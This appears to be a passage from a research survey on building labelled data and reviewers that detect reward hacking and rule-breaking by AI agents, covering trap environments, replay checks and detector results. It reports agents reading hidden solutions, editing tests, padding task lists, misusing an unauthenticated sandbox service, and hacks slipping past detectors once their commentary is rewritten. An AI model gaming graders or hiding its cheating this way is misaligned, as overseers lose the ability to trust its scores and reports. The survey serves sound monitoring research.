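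Both collections are still difficult for newer models. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) tested inexpensive models on six sets of reward-hacking examples. Four of the models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other sets, and the share of hacks they caught was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. MALT and TRACE were the only sets in which agents used tools over many turns, but they also differ from the others in their tasks, length and types of hack, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made them harder. The study left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens.

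### Setting a trap

To set a trap, a developer builds a known loophole into a working environment and adds software that records when an agent uses it and automatically labels the run. The agent gets an ordinary task and no instruction to cheat. If it uses the loophole, the misbehaviour is natural even though the opportunity is artificial, because the agent chose to cheat.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built traps into TextArena, a collection of text games. Their software passes the agent's moves to the game and adds a simulated file system that the agent can explore. For each planted hack, a function takes the agent's latest action and what the agent could see at the time, and returns 1 if the action uses the hack and 0 otherwise.

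| Planted hack | Games | What the software flags | Average hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | 13 | Opening the file that contains the answer | 12.7% |
| Bug in the game's code | 5 | Making a move that exploits the bug | 34.8% |
| Opponent's instructions, readable | 8 | Opening the file | 17.5% |
| Opponent's instructions, editable | 8 | Adding text to the file | 3.8% |

The bugs are specific to each game. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the game accepts shorter guesses and fills in the missing letters correctly. Tower of Hanoi lets the player put a large disk on a smaller one. The hacking rate is the share of three-game sessions in which the agent used the hack at least once, averaged over 12 models.

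A developer can't choose how often agents will misbehave when given the chance. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of sessions but opened the hidden solution in only 10%. Models generally hacked more as the games got harder, and some still hacked when the instructions forbade it. In a separate experiment with ten games in a row, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. Longer sessions would therefore produce more examples, but many would repeat the same hack.

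In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 realistic programming and system-administration tasks. They added a folder named "admin" that held the reference solution and the grading tests, as if someone had left them there by mistake. A file watcher logged every attempt to read or change those files. The researchers ran five agents on every task, once with no warning and once with each of four warnings. The table shows the runs with no warning, the most general warning and the most specific warning.

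| Agent's model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the admin folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

Across all five conditions, including the one with no warning, the software flagged 359 of the 2,183 completed runs (16.4%). The experiment cost about $2,500, or about $7 per flagged run. In ScopeJudge, by comparison, each confirmed violation took about 65 expert judgements.

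Roth and colleagues call this method "sound but not complete". Every flag corresponds to a real access to the files, but an agent that cheats in any other way goes unflagged.

Even an agent that did open the files may not have misbehaved. A note in the admin folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid opening them, and in the unwarned runs the task didn't forbid it either. In one of those runs, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The software gave that run the same label as a run in which an agent copied the solution and didn't report it. Roth and colleagues note that in the TextArena games, an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and a weak model may trigger a bug by accident.

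The positive examples also lack variety. In the terminal tasks, they all involve the same folder. When agents had only the general warning, half of the first accesses to it came in the first quarter of the run. A reviewer could learn to look for that folder near the start without learning much about reward hacking.

### Breaking a written rule

A policy violation depends on a rule as well as an action. A $600 transfer, for example, becomes a violation if a rule limits transfers to $500. To plant a violation, a developer can either get an agent to break a rule or keep the transcript unchanged and write a rule that the agent's actions violate.

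*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) generates violations in simulated environments that can be reset. It fills in a template such as "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]" to get "Each transfer must not exceed $500". The template comes with a short program that compares the amount with the limit. One model writes a user request intended to cause a violation. Another model, which never sees the rule, acts as the agent and proposes an action. The software runs the action, and the program checks it against the rule. The label depends on what the agent did, since the agent may respond to the request unexpectedly.

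Every violation in Shang and colleagues' test set uses a tool that the rules allow, so a reviewer has to check the details of the action, not just look for forbidden tools. The researchers drop any case the program can't decide. In a blind check of 100 test cases, the reviewer's judgements matched 98% of the labels.

They also trained Qwen3-14B to check actions before they run. On test environments similar to those in training, it then let through 8.2% of violating cases, down from 19.6%, but blocked 7.5% of innocent cases, up from 3.6%. The training teaches the model to compare an action with a rule. The agents in these examples never knew the rule, so the examples can't show a reviewer how an agent behaves when it knowingly ignores a rule or tries to hide that it has broken one.

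*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) made the rule available to the agent and set a trap around it. Its 97 scenarios take place in simulated organisations. In one, two people have to sign off a payment, and the agent can see in the payment tool that only one has done so. The people who could give the second approval are away, so the agent can't finish the task without breaking the rule. A program then checks the logs and the server's state to see whether the agent made the payment.

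The 12 models broke rules written in an internal document in 32.2% of runs. That rose to 43.6% when the software instructed them to finish the job and sent them back to work whenever they stopped early. When the user stated the same rules directly, the rates were 4.7% without this pressure and 8.5% with it. Agents under pressure violated document rules 1,016 times, and in 98.3% of those cases the rule had already appeared on the agent's screen. Lee and colleagues also made a version of each scenario in which the same action is allowed. Transcripts from those versions could teach a reviewer that the action alone doesn't show whether an agent broke a rule.

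Writing new rules for old transcripts avoids having to run the agents again. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes a dataset of 60,000 transcript-rule pairs, built from 733 existing transcripts and 2,195 rules written for them. Each pair is labelled as a violation or not. A second round of labelling agreed with the first on 89.8% of pairs, so about one in ten labels is in doubt. As in AgentPolicyForge, the agents had never seen the rules they broke.

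A program can apply a rule consistently but still wrongly. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) wrote scripts to label customer-service transcripts against four rules that each combined several facts. One rule prohibited booking a flight through an airport that the user hadn't named. When a user asked for New York and the agent booked a flight using JFK, one of the city's airports, the script counted it as a violation. After an audit, Nagarajan and colleagues dropped two of the four rules as ambiguous and corrected the labels for the other two. One of the remaining rules concerned payments and refunds above $100, and the original script had added up catalogue prices instead of the amounts actually paid or refunded.

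More careful programming can't fix a rulebook that allows two answers. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) examined the rules for two simulated customer-service desks and found 17 such ambiguities. The airline's rules forbid changes to a basic economy flight, but they also let any passenger pay for a better cabin. No rule covers whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. Some agents did this and others refused, and the rules support both decisions.

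Gaps of this kind affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. On those tasks, agents succeeded in 37% of attempts, compared with 51% on the rest, and their results varied more between attempts. A later release of the benchmark fixed the tasks one at a time by changing the user's instructions or the expected answer. It allowed the upgrade trick in one task and forbade it in another, although the same clause applied to both. A reviewer that judged both tasks by the rulebook alone would get one of them wrong.

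One solution is to leave such cases out, as Nagarajan and colleagues did with their two ambiguous rules. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a set of 72 violating and 80 clean runs. To build it, a model first looked for runs whose documentation states an enforceable rule and whose actions seem relevant to that rule. Leaving out unclear cases makes the labels more reliable, but a reviewer trained only on clear ones gets no practice at recognising cases that a rule doesn't settle. A developer who wants to keep the disputed cases could add "unclear" as a third answer, or rewrite the rule before running the agents.

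### Comparing the methods

The best method depends partly on what the reviewer has to learn. Editing and traps can identify the exact command that broke the rules, so they are better suited to training a reviewer to locate misbehaviour within a transcript. The labels in MALT and TRACE apply to whole transcripts, so somebody would still have to find the commands. Editing and writing can cover kinds of misbehaviour that agents rarely show, whereas a trap produces examples only if agents fall into it.

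| Method | Realism | Certainty of the label | Cost | Did the actions run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a real transcript | Real task and mostly real commands, but a model writes the misbehaviour and its effects | The place is certain; whether the hack would have worked is a judgement | Model time for the edit and audits, plus people to settle disputes | The original commands did, but the inserted ones did not |
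| Telling an agent to misbehave | Real run, but the agent is following orders and often states its plan | The instruction is certain; someone must check that the agent followed it | A full run, edits to the reasoning and human review | Yes |
| Writing the whole transcript | Believable to engineers, but short and with invented outputs | The intended type is known; people must confirm that the hack is there | Model time and human review; engineers rejected about one in five for TRACE | No |
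| Setting a trap | The agent chooses to misbehave, but the opportunity is artificial | Use of the loophole is certain; whether it counts as misbehaviour depends on the rules | Design work, then about $7 per flagged run in the terminal tasks | Yes |

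## Confirming by execution that the misbehaviour happened

An edited transcript can show ten passing tests even though nobody ran the command that supposedly produced them. Executable replay reruns the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment to check whether the planted command works and whether the rewritten outputs are correct. A second, slightly altered run shows how much of the score depended on the planted misbehaviour.

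### Replaying the date-parser run

The replay starts from the environment as it was before command 1, with the same files and software versions and, if the task involves chance, the same random seed. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) advises stating everything a replay holds fixed, and resetting the environment between attempts if the agent's tools can change it. A program then issues the eight recorded commands in order, so no model has to make any decisions.

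The program compares each new output with the recorded one. If the injector had failed to correct command 8, the replay would print "10 passed" where the transcript has "7 passed", and the comparison would fail. For an unedited run, the program can also compare the environment's final state with the recorded one, usually through a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. An edited transcript has no recorded final state because the edited run never took place, so the replay produces that state for the first time.

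Matching outputs show that the eight commands produce a report of ten passing tests. To find out whether command 4 is the reason, the program needs a counterfactual run, which changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. It can leave out command 4, or run all eight commands and then repeat the tests with an untouched copy of the set-up file. Either way, only seven tests pass. Combining the two methods also shows how the plant differs from honest work.

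| Commands run | Tests passed, as reported in the run | Tests passed with the untouched set-up |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All except the test set-up edit (command 4) | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All except the parser edit (command 2) | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The edit to the test set-up raises the reported result without improving the parser, while the parser edit improves the parser without raising the reported result. A lower score when a command is left out is therefore not enough to show that the command was misbehaviour. In the honest run, which has no planted misbehaviour, leaving out the parser edit lowers the result from seven to four, even though that edit is exactly what the user asked for.

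### When a command gives the agent information

Replaying a run without one of its commands works badly as a check if the agent learned something from that command. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software-repair task in which the agent searched the project's version history, found the official fix and copied it. If a replay left out the command that displayed the fix, the later commands would still write the copied code into the project, and the tests would still pass.

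Luo and colleagues changed the environment instead. They removed the fix from the version history, confirmed that the recorded command could no longer retrieve it, and had agents attempt the task from scratch. On another task, the change blocked the replay as intended, but a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere on the system, and an agent read it in one of seven fresh attempts. Blocking a replay closes only the route that one agent took. For exploits that use the version history, Luo and colleagues also compared what the command displayed with what the agent submitted, which is an easy way to check whether the agent used what it found.

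Another option is to let the agent decide again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) restores the exact state before a given step, has the model choose that step again, and lets it continue. The model may choose differently each time, so the method needs many runs and yields a range of outcomes. Redoing an early step also means redoing every later one, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore attributes the outcome to the latest step at which a fresh choice still clearly changes it. In one example, a message tricks a customer-support agent into issuing a refund, and that step is the decision to refund, one step before the refund command. Localisation labels have to specify which of these two steps the reviewer should name.

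A check doesn't always have to rerun every step. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, take some steps from the record and run the others live. They tested this on six recorded failures by altering the code that guards an agent's tools. Their method caught every alteration that let the recorded unsafe action through, while a version that took every step from the record caught none. Confirming a plant also requires running some steps live. In the date-parser example, the set-up edit and the tests have to run live, because a replay that took command 7's output from the edited transcript would confirm whatever the injector had written.

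### Separating cheating from honest failure

An agent's score can be higher than its real progress because it cheated, or because it made mistakes that the scoring didn't catch. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, used replay to tell the two apart. The agent's task was to match customer orders with delivery records. For each required order, it had to record what was delivered, cite the evidence, and then mark the order complete. It had ten tools and could take at most 30 actions. Its visible score was the share of orders on its list that were marked complete.

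Two of the tools make cheating easy. One lets the agent remove orders from the list, and the other lets it mark an order complete without doing the work. A program hidden from the agent checks whether every required order has a correct entry.

To label a run, Kezendirane replays the actions in a fresh simulator. Every result and the hash of the final state must match the record. Before each action, the program checks whether the agent is about to remove an unfinished required order, or to mark an order complete without an entry that cites that order's own evidence. Either counts as an attempt to cheat. The program then repairs the final state by putting the removed orders back or clearing the unsupported completion marks, and recalculates the score. If the score falls, the attempt succeeded.

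Kezendirane illustrates this with three scripted runs that have six required orders each.

| What the agent did | Visible score | Correct orders | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on all six, made errors in three, marked all six complete | 1.0 | 3 of 6 | 1.0 |
| Finished three, marked all six complete | 1.0 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |
| Finished three, removed the other three from the list | 1.0 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |

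The visible score and the real progress are the same in all three runs, so labelling runs by the gap between them would count the honest failure as cheating. The repair does not change the honest agent's score because that agent had done some work on every order it marked complete.

### How weaker and stronger reviewers did

Kezendirane ran an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and kept 58 of its 60 runs for the main comparison. Fourteen contained an attempt to cheat, and 12 of those attempts raised the score. Of the remaining runs, 35 were honest failures and nine were honest successes.

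Three models reviewed the transcripts under two sets of instructions. The narrow set counted only the two forbidden actions as manipulation, while the broad set counted any action that raises the visible score without real progress. The AUROC figures measure how well each model separated the manipulation attempts from the 29 honest failures whose score was higher than their real progress.

| Reviewer | Instructions | Attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | AUROC |
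|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Narrow | 2 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Broad | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Narrow | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Broad | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Narrow | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Broad | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules | – | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

The 8B model flagged most attempts under one set of instructions and missed most of the cheating under the other. Gemini separated cheating from honest failure better under both sets. Before running the study, Kezendirane set a target that a model would meet if, under the broad instructions, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.70 and flagged no more than 20% of honest failures. Gemini met the target and the 8B model didn't. But there were only 14 attempts, so the 95% interval for Gemini's AUROC of 0.80 is wide, from 0.66 to 0.93. The fixed rules scored almost perfectly,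 but they restate the definitions behind the labels, so their score is little evidence of how well they would catch a new trick.

Gemini was also much better at the task itself, completing nine of ten clean runs while the 8B model completed two. That fits the idea that a reviewer has to understand the work it reviews, but the models also differ in many other ways.

Extra evidence made each reviewer worse on one measure. In the runs tabulated above, the reviewers saw the full log of actions and a list of the changes each action made, which nearly gave away the answer. With the log alone, the 8B model flagged 10 honest failures instead of 20 under the narrow instructions, and Gemini caught 11 attempts instead of nine under the broad ones. However, Gemini also flagged three honest failures instead of one.

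A larger set of runs by a 3B agent suggests that the 8B model tended to flag ordinary work in general. Under the narrow instructions, the 8B model flagged 48% of 162 honest failures, but also 35% of 113 honest successes. Nearly all of the failures had a visible score below their real progress, because the agent had done correct work without marking it complete.

Kezendirane also scripted a trick that neither set of instructions mentioned. An agent that has finished two of four required orders scores 0.5. If it adds two orders from outside the task and completes them, it has finished four of six and scores 0.67. Gemini flagged none of 25 such runs, even under the broad instructions, which cover the trick without mentioning it. 82 of its 100 explanations mentioned the extra orders, but it didn't treat them as manipulation.

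The 8B model, given the narrow instructions and the log alone, flagged all 25 misbehaving runs and none of 25 similar honest runs. It also cited the right command every time. But all 25 explanations claimed that the agent had removed required orders, when it had added unnecessary ones. This is a problem for training, because a reward based on the verdict and the cited command would give the model full marks for a false explanation.

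The labelling program has a similar weakness. Without the separate repair that Kezendirane wrote for the padded list, the replay would have matched the record perfectly and the program would have labelled the run an honest failure. The experiment also covers only one invented task. Flash-Lite is a cheap model, and Kezendirane ran it with minimal reasoning, so better reviewers may well recognise the trick.

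### Attempts and successful exploits

Suppose the agent tries to cheat by editing the test set-up but makes a typing error, so the testing software ignores the edit. Seven tests pass, as before. If the label depends on the score, the run would be labelled clean despite the attempt.

HACKTRACE shows what a detector learns from each kind of label. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solve programming-contest problems in up to three rounds. In one version the agent could edit both its solution and the tests, and in the other it could edit only its solution. The researchers prompted the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". Dropping that phrase made little difference when the agent could edit the tests. It took shortcuts in 16.3% of runs with the phrase and 19.5% without it.

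A run counts as an attempt if GPT-5.4 judged that its final files contained a shortcut, such as weakened tests or hard-coded answers. An attempt counts as a success only if the solution passes the visible tests and then fails a hidden set of 12 tests. Running the tests therefore helps confirm successes, but the attempt label depends on GPT-5.4's judgement alone. A person who checked 305 of the labels without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts agreed with 97% of them.

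The 15,200 test runs in which the agent could edit the tests included 2,478 attempts at misbehaviour. Of these, 333 succeeded, and 80% of the successes were on three problems. Labelling by success would mark the 2,145 failed attempts as clean.

Detectors trained on successes are bad at spotting attempts, and the shortage of successful examples isn't the main reason. Jiang and colleagues trained two kinds of detector on 294 attempts and, separately, on 294 successes from the same problems. When the detectors had to pick out attempts, those trained on attempts reached an AUROC of 0.94 and 0.99, and those trained on successes only 0.44 and 0.18. The detectors trained on successes could tell a successful shortcut from an honest pass (0.85 and 0.93), but not a failed shortcut from an honest failure (0.47 and 0.16). Removing the failed attempts that had been wrongly labelled "clean" from their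 training examples raised their overall scores to 0.51 and 0.65, so the wrong labels explain only part of the problem.

The choice of label mattered much less when the agent could edit only its solution, a setting in which 4,304 of 5,466 attempts succeeded. Some detectors did equally well with either label. Training on successes generally worked better for identifying which shortcuts had succeeded. A reviewer looking for misbehaviour should learn from attempts, though a developer deciding whether to trust a score needs to know which attempts succeeded. Most of these detectors are small classifiers that read the code or the agent's internal activity, so the exact figures may not apply to a language model that reads transcripts.

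Failed attempts are also easy to overlook when labelling. Jiang and colleagues first had GPT-5.4 judge only runs that had passed or changed the visible tests, and they skipped very short solutions. When they widened the search, they found another 8,413 attempts, about a quarter of the final total. Many came from runs in which the agent had emptied the test file and written no solution.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, follows the same principle. It counts an exploit attempt if the agent carried out the action and the commands themselves make the purpose clear, even if the agent later reversed the action or something blocked it. Models review every run, and people check each finding against the commands, the instructions and the grader.

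A plant that fails on replay can therefore still be useful. The developer can put the real outputs into the transcript and label it as a failed attempt, which gives the reviewer an example that a search for suspiciously high scores would miss.

### What the transcript leaves out

A transcript often doesn't show how the grader worked or which files it read. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model could detect reward hacking without that information. For each of 40 transcripts, some with reward hacking and some without, the model received the task description, the transcript and the final result. Over three tries per transcript, its average accuracy was 36.4%. By majority vote, it missed 65% of the hacking runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones.

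The 36.4% result is worse than a coin toss. Missing information should lower a reviewer's results no further than chance, so the model may have applied a different standard from the human annotators, or the sample may have been unusually misleading. The model was not weak, since Zheng and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 for the model calls in their evaluation. METR's best reviewers did far better, so this result is a poor guide to transcript reviewers in general.

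Zheng and colleagues fill the gaps with records kept by the system that runs the agent. The table applies their categories to the date parser.

| Evidence | What it can show | In the date-parser example |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | What the agent tried | The agent edited the test set-up |
| Grader's source code | Whether the attempt could affect the score | Whether the official grader loads the agent's set-up file or a clean copy |
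| Event log | What passed from the agent to the grader | Whether the grader read the edited file |
| Outcome record | Which score the system recorded, and where it came from | 10 of 10, or 7 of 10 if the grader used a clean copy |
| Task configuration | Whether the environment made the exploit possible | Whether the agent had permission to edit the file |

The grader's source code and the outcome record matter because agents often try things that can't work. Zheng and colleagues' annotators found 419 separate exploits in 314 hacking transcripts. In roughly a fifth of them, the agent relied on something in its workspace that the grader never used. The annotators could tell only because the grader's output or the reward records were still available.

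An event log can also reveal an exploit that couldn't be predicted from the task files. One agent had to place its answers in a folder it wasn't allowed to write to. It found that the service controlling its sandbox accepted commands without a password, and used that service to put a file in the folder. The grader rejected the file and the score was zero, but Zheng and colleagues still count this as a violation.

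With these records, their system gave the right verdict on 121 of the 126 runs it judged, or 96%. It abstained on another 18, and counting those as errors lowers the accuracy to 84%. The runs included reference solutions, honest attempts at exploitable tasks and replays of known exploits. They were not the 40 transcripts from the other test, so the difference between 36% and 96% doesn't measure how much the extra evidence helps. A more useful result is that the system passed none of the 60 replayed exploits as clean. It identified 50, abstained on eight, and wrongly concluded in two that the agent had left the loophole alone.

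Even a complete event log needs interpretation. In one task, an agent had to make a simulated robot walk. It submitted a program that, when the grader ran it, changed the robot's description so that the robot weighed almost nothing. The log would show the grader making this change. Zheng and colleagues' system attributed it to the agent only because a model read the submitted program and its editing history. Adding such model checks brings the cost to $5 to $10 per run, while checks that use only the event log take under two minutes and need no model.

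In hack-verifiable environments such as those of Roth and colleagues, the software logs the use of a planted loophole as it happens, so no one has to reconstruct events afterwards.

### Where replay falls short

Kezendirane's simulator always gives the same result for the same actions, but most environments don't. Timestamps and temporary files change from run to run, so a program that hashes the whole system will report a mismatch even when nothing important has changed. Speed test results depend on the machine, and training a model twice can give different scores, so replays of these need a tolerance and several runs of each version. One hack in HackBench raised a speed score by almost half, which would stand out from ordinary variation, but a gain of 1% might not.

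Tasks that use the internet are even harder to check by replay. If an agent downloaded an answer from a page that has since disappeared, the replay will fail even though the misbehaviour happened. A developer can save the page's contents during the original run and serve them again, but a counterfactual run may request a page that nobody saved. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, have effects that nobody wants to repeat. Shah uses mock tools and leaves real tools with such effects out of scope.

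The edited research runs in HackBench have several of these problems. Li and colleagues don't describe running the inserted commands, and because many of the tasks involve training models, a full replay could take as much compute as the original run. If the agent saved its trained models, a developer could restore one and run only the inserted command and the evaluation, which would be enough to confirm a hack that alters the grader. To confirm a hack that adds test answers to the training data, the developer would also have to train the model again, because the effect appears only after retraining.

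Some misbehaviour leaves nothing for a test to measure. If an agent runs an experiment five times and reports only the best result, the misbehaviour is an omission, so there is no command to remove. An agent that reads a private file it was told not to open may leave every file and score unchanged. A replay can confirm that it opened the file, but that is a violation only because of the rule. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that fetched the opening lines of an article, falsely claimed that the article supported its answer, and received full credit. They judged the credit unearned but didn't call it reward hacking, because nothing in the run showed that the agent received the credit because of the false claim.

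Replay also cannot show intent. It would give the same result whether the agent edited the test set-up to cheat or because it misunderstood the file. Luo and colleagues require direct evidence of three things before they call a pass reward hacking: a way round the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection to the grade. Two of them independently labelled 39 runs. They agreed on 34 when deciding only whether the agent had earned its pass, and on 31 when they also had to separate reward hacking from other unearned passes. One labeller was consistently harsher than the other.

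Sometimes the commands alone are enough to establish intent. One agent knew the first six characters of the correct answer and invented a constant that made its output begin with them. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for that. In an edited transcript, however, there is no intent to establish, because no agent chose the planted command. Labels for such transcripts should describe what the commands do and leave out motives.

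### Checking plants and checking flags

A developer can use replay before training, to check the plants, or during training, to check what the reviewer flags. Checking plants is simpler because the developer knows which command to test and has to test it only once, however often the transcript appears in training. If the outputs in the transcript don't match those from the replay, the developer can replace them with the real ones. If the score doesn't change, the plant is a failed attempt or belongs to a type that the score can't measure.

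Discarding every plant that fails the replay would make the labels more reliable, but it would leave a training set made up mostly of hacks that change a score. The set would lose all the selective reporting and most of the rule violations. These need a different check, such as comparing the agent's report with all the results in the transcript.

During training, most flags don't need a replay because a program can compare them with the label. Replay is useful when the reviewer flags something the label doesn't cover. The original agent may have cheated without anyone noticing, and scoring against a fixed label would then penalise the reviewer for a correct flag. Replaying the transcript with and without the flagged command, and also scoring both versions with a trusted grader, could show that the flag was correct.

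Checking the reviewer's flags takes far more runs than checking the plants. Suppose there are 1,000 transcripts with one plant each, and the reviewer makes eight attempts at each transcript. Checking every plant with two runs takes 2,000 runs. Checking one flag from every attempt with two runs takes 16,000, and each further training pass through the transcripts adds more. Saving the results for commands that the reviewer has flagged before would reduce the number of runs, as would replaying only the flags that disagree with the label. A reviewer could also supply evidence that takes less compute to check, such as a date that the parser still gets wrong.

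The trusted grader is essential. If the reward depended only on whether the reported score fell, a reviewer could flag the parser edit in the honest run and be rewarded when the score dropped from seven to four, even though the edit was legitimate.

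## Clean transcripts and clues that give the plant away

A reviewer trained only on transcripts with planted misbehaviour can get full reward without reading them, because "misbehaved" is always the right verdict. Adding a few clean transcripts barely helps. If nine in ten transcripts contain a plant, flagging all of them still gets 90% of the reward. With equal numbers of clean and planted transcripts, giving the same verdict every time gets only half, so the reviewer has to find some difference between the two groups to do better.

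Training can produce a reviewer that flags nearly everything, even when the task is to sort good answers from bad. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-4B for this task on examples of bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The trained model missed little misbehaviour in almost every category, but it wrongly flagged between 64% and 93% of benign answers. The training data didn't have to pair each bad answer with a good answer to the same request, which may have contributed to the false alarms.

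A reviewer may also learn to tell planted transcripts from clean ones by a difference that has nothing to do with misbehaviour. If the injector edited only the transcripts with plants, a reviewer could earn full reward by recognising signs of editing, and it would do just as well on any test built the same way. It would find nothing in real transcripts, because no injector has edited them.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that 1,000 training questions were enough for reinforcement learning to reliably produce agents that took such a shortcut, choosing a tool because of an irrelevant cue. Half the questions suited a web search and half suited a Python program, and the cue was added to one half.

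### Signs of editing

GLM-5.2 wrote all the planted commands in HackBench, but Li and colleagues also used runs by GPT-5.5. A reviewer that can tell the two models apart could find some of the plants by their style.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice this kind of substitution. They replaced assistant turns in ordinary chat conversations with text from another source and asked 14 models to judge whether a turn was original. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an AUROC of 0.80 without training for the task. A reviewer rewarded for noticing would probably do better, although terminal commands may contain fewer stylistic clues than chat. When asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replaced turns, so a developer can't count on a reviewer's explanations to reveal that it has noticed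 the editing.

Inserted text was harder to detect when it imitated the original model's own answers, so an injector could work from examples of the agent's commands. Hidden formatting was another clue. One program added tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited those tags as evidence of where the messages came from. Removing the tags changed the results. Running every transcript, with or without a plant, through the same software would avoid this problem.

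Inconsistent outputs, such as two copies of a test report with different totals, can also give the plant away. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) avoids this by executing the edited run. Its injector inserts harmful actions into honest runs of agents that operate a desktop computer, and later screens show the real effects. The researchers keep a run only if the inserted actions work without errors, achieve their aim and leave a coherent transcript. But if a developer re-executes only the planted runs, their dates and timings may set them apart from the clean ones, so the developer needs to re-execute the clean runs too.

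### Talk of cheating: Terminal Wrench

An agent's own commentary can reveal its misbehaviour before the reviewer looks at any commands. To measure how much this matters, *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) told agents to pass the automatic checks on 1,860 terminal tasks from public benchmarks without solving the tasks as intended, and confirmed that 331 environments were hackable. The dataset contains 3,632 exploit transcripts from three models and 2,352 clean transcripts from agents that solved the tasks without any instruction to hack.

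The researchers made two altered copies of each exploit transcript. In one, a model rewrote the agent's commentary to remove explicit mentions of hacking. In the other, they deleted the commentary and kept only the commands and outputs. GPT-5.4 then gave every transcript a suspicion score.

| Exploit transcripts | AUROC | Detection rate at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original commentary | 0.97 | 0.82 |
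| Mentions of hacking rewritten | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| No commentary | 0.92 | 0.44 |

At a 5% false positive rate, the reviewer goes from catching four hacks in five to catching fewer than half, even though the fall in AUROC looks small. Some of the evidence it lost was fair, such as an agent's true statement that it will fake a result. But these agents were instructed to cheat, and their commentary often repeats the instruction. Agents that find a shortcut for themselves may say less. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which leaves optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports that agents named the shortcut or questioned its validity in 59% of 681 reward-hacking runs. A reviewer that relies on such remarks would struggle with the other 41%.

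The comparison is flawed because Bercovich and colleagues altered only the exploit transcripts, so the clean ones kept their commentary in all three conditions. This matters less for GPT-5.4, which was not trained on these transcripts, but a reviewer trained on them would quickly learn to treat missing commentary as a sign of a hack.

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, took more care when they used synthetic transcripts to choose instructions for AI reviewers. They removed the agent's reasoning and any secret assignment from every transcript. Half of the transcripts were clean, and they used separate filters to detect unrealistic passages and known quirks of the generating process.

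Quan and colleagues found that removing the reasoning lowered Qwen Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950, raised that of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849, and left GPT-5 Nano's unchanged. A developer could train the reviewer on both versions of each transcript, so that it learns to use the reasoning without depending on it.

### What the cheap detector had learned

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter detector on Terminal Wrench. The detector runs on a laptop and, by their rough estimate, costs about a ten-thousandth as much per transcript as GPT-5.4.

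Belenky and colleagues first showed that the original transcripts were easy to classify. A program that only counted words in the first two actions reached an AUROC of about 0.97, because the transcripts still contained the instruction to hack. GPT-5.4 had done no better with the whole transcript. They therefore used the version with rewritten commentary, but 34% of its exploit transcripts still seemed to reveal the agent's assignment, in phrases such as "authorized Red Team QA Agent". They dropped those transcripts and kept all versions of a task together in either the training data or the test data.

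| Detector's training input | Test input | AUROC | Detection rate at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Full transcript | 0.9467 | 0.83 |
| Full transcript | Commands and outputs only | 0.6213 | 0.09 |
| Commands and outputs only | Commands and outputs only | 0.7631 | 0.23 |

The fall to 0.6213 shows that the first detector had learned mainly from what agents wrote about their work. It doesn't show that the commands are uninformative, because this detector had never seen a transcript without commentary. The second detector, trained only on commands and outputs, did better but still missed more than three-quarters of the hacks at a 5% false positive rate. It tended to catch agents that searched for the checking program and miss those whose commands looked like ordinary file browsing.

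Claude Haiku rewrote the commentary in 30 transcripts that the first detector had caught, using neutral technical language and leaving the commands unchanged. Seven of the hacks then went undetected. Formatting mattered little, since removing or shuffling the marks that separate commands from outputs lowered the AUROC by at most 0.005.

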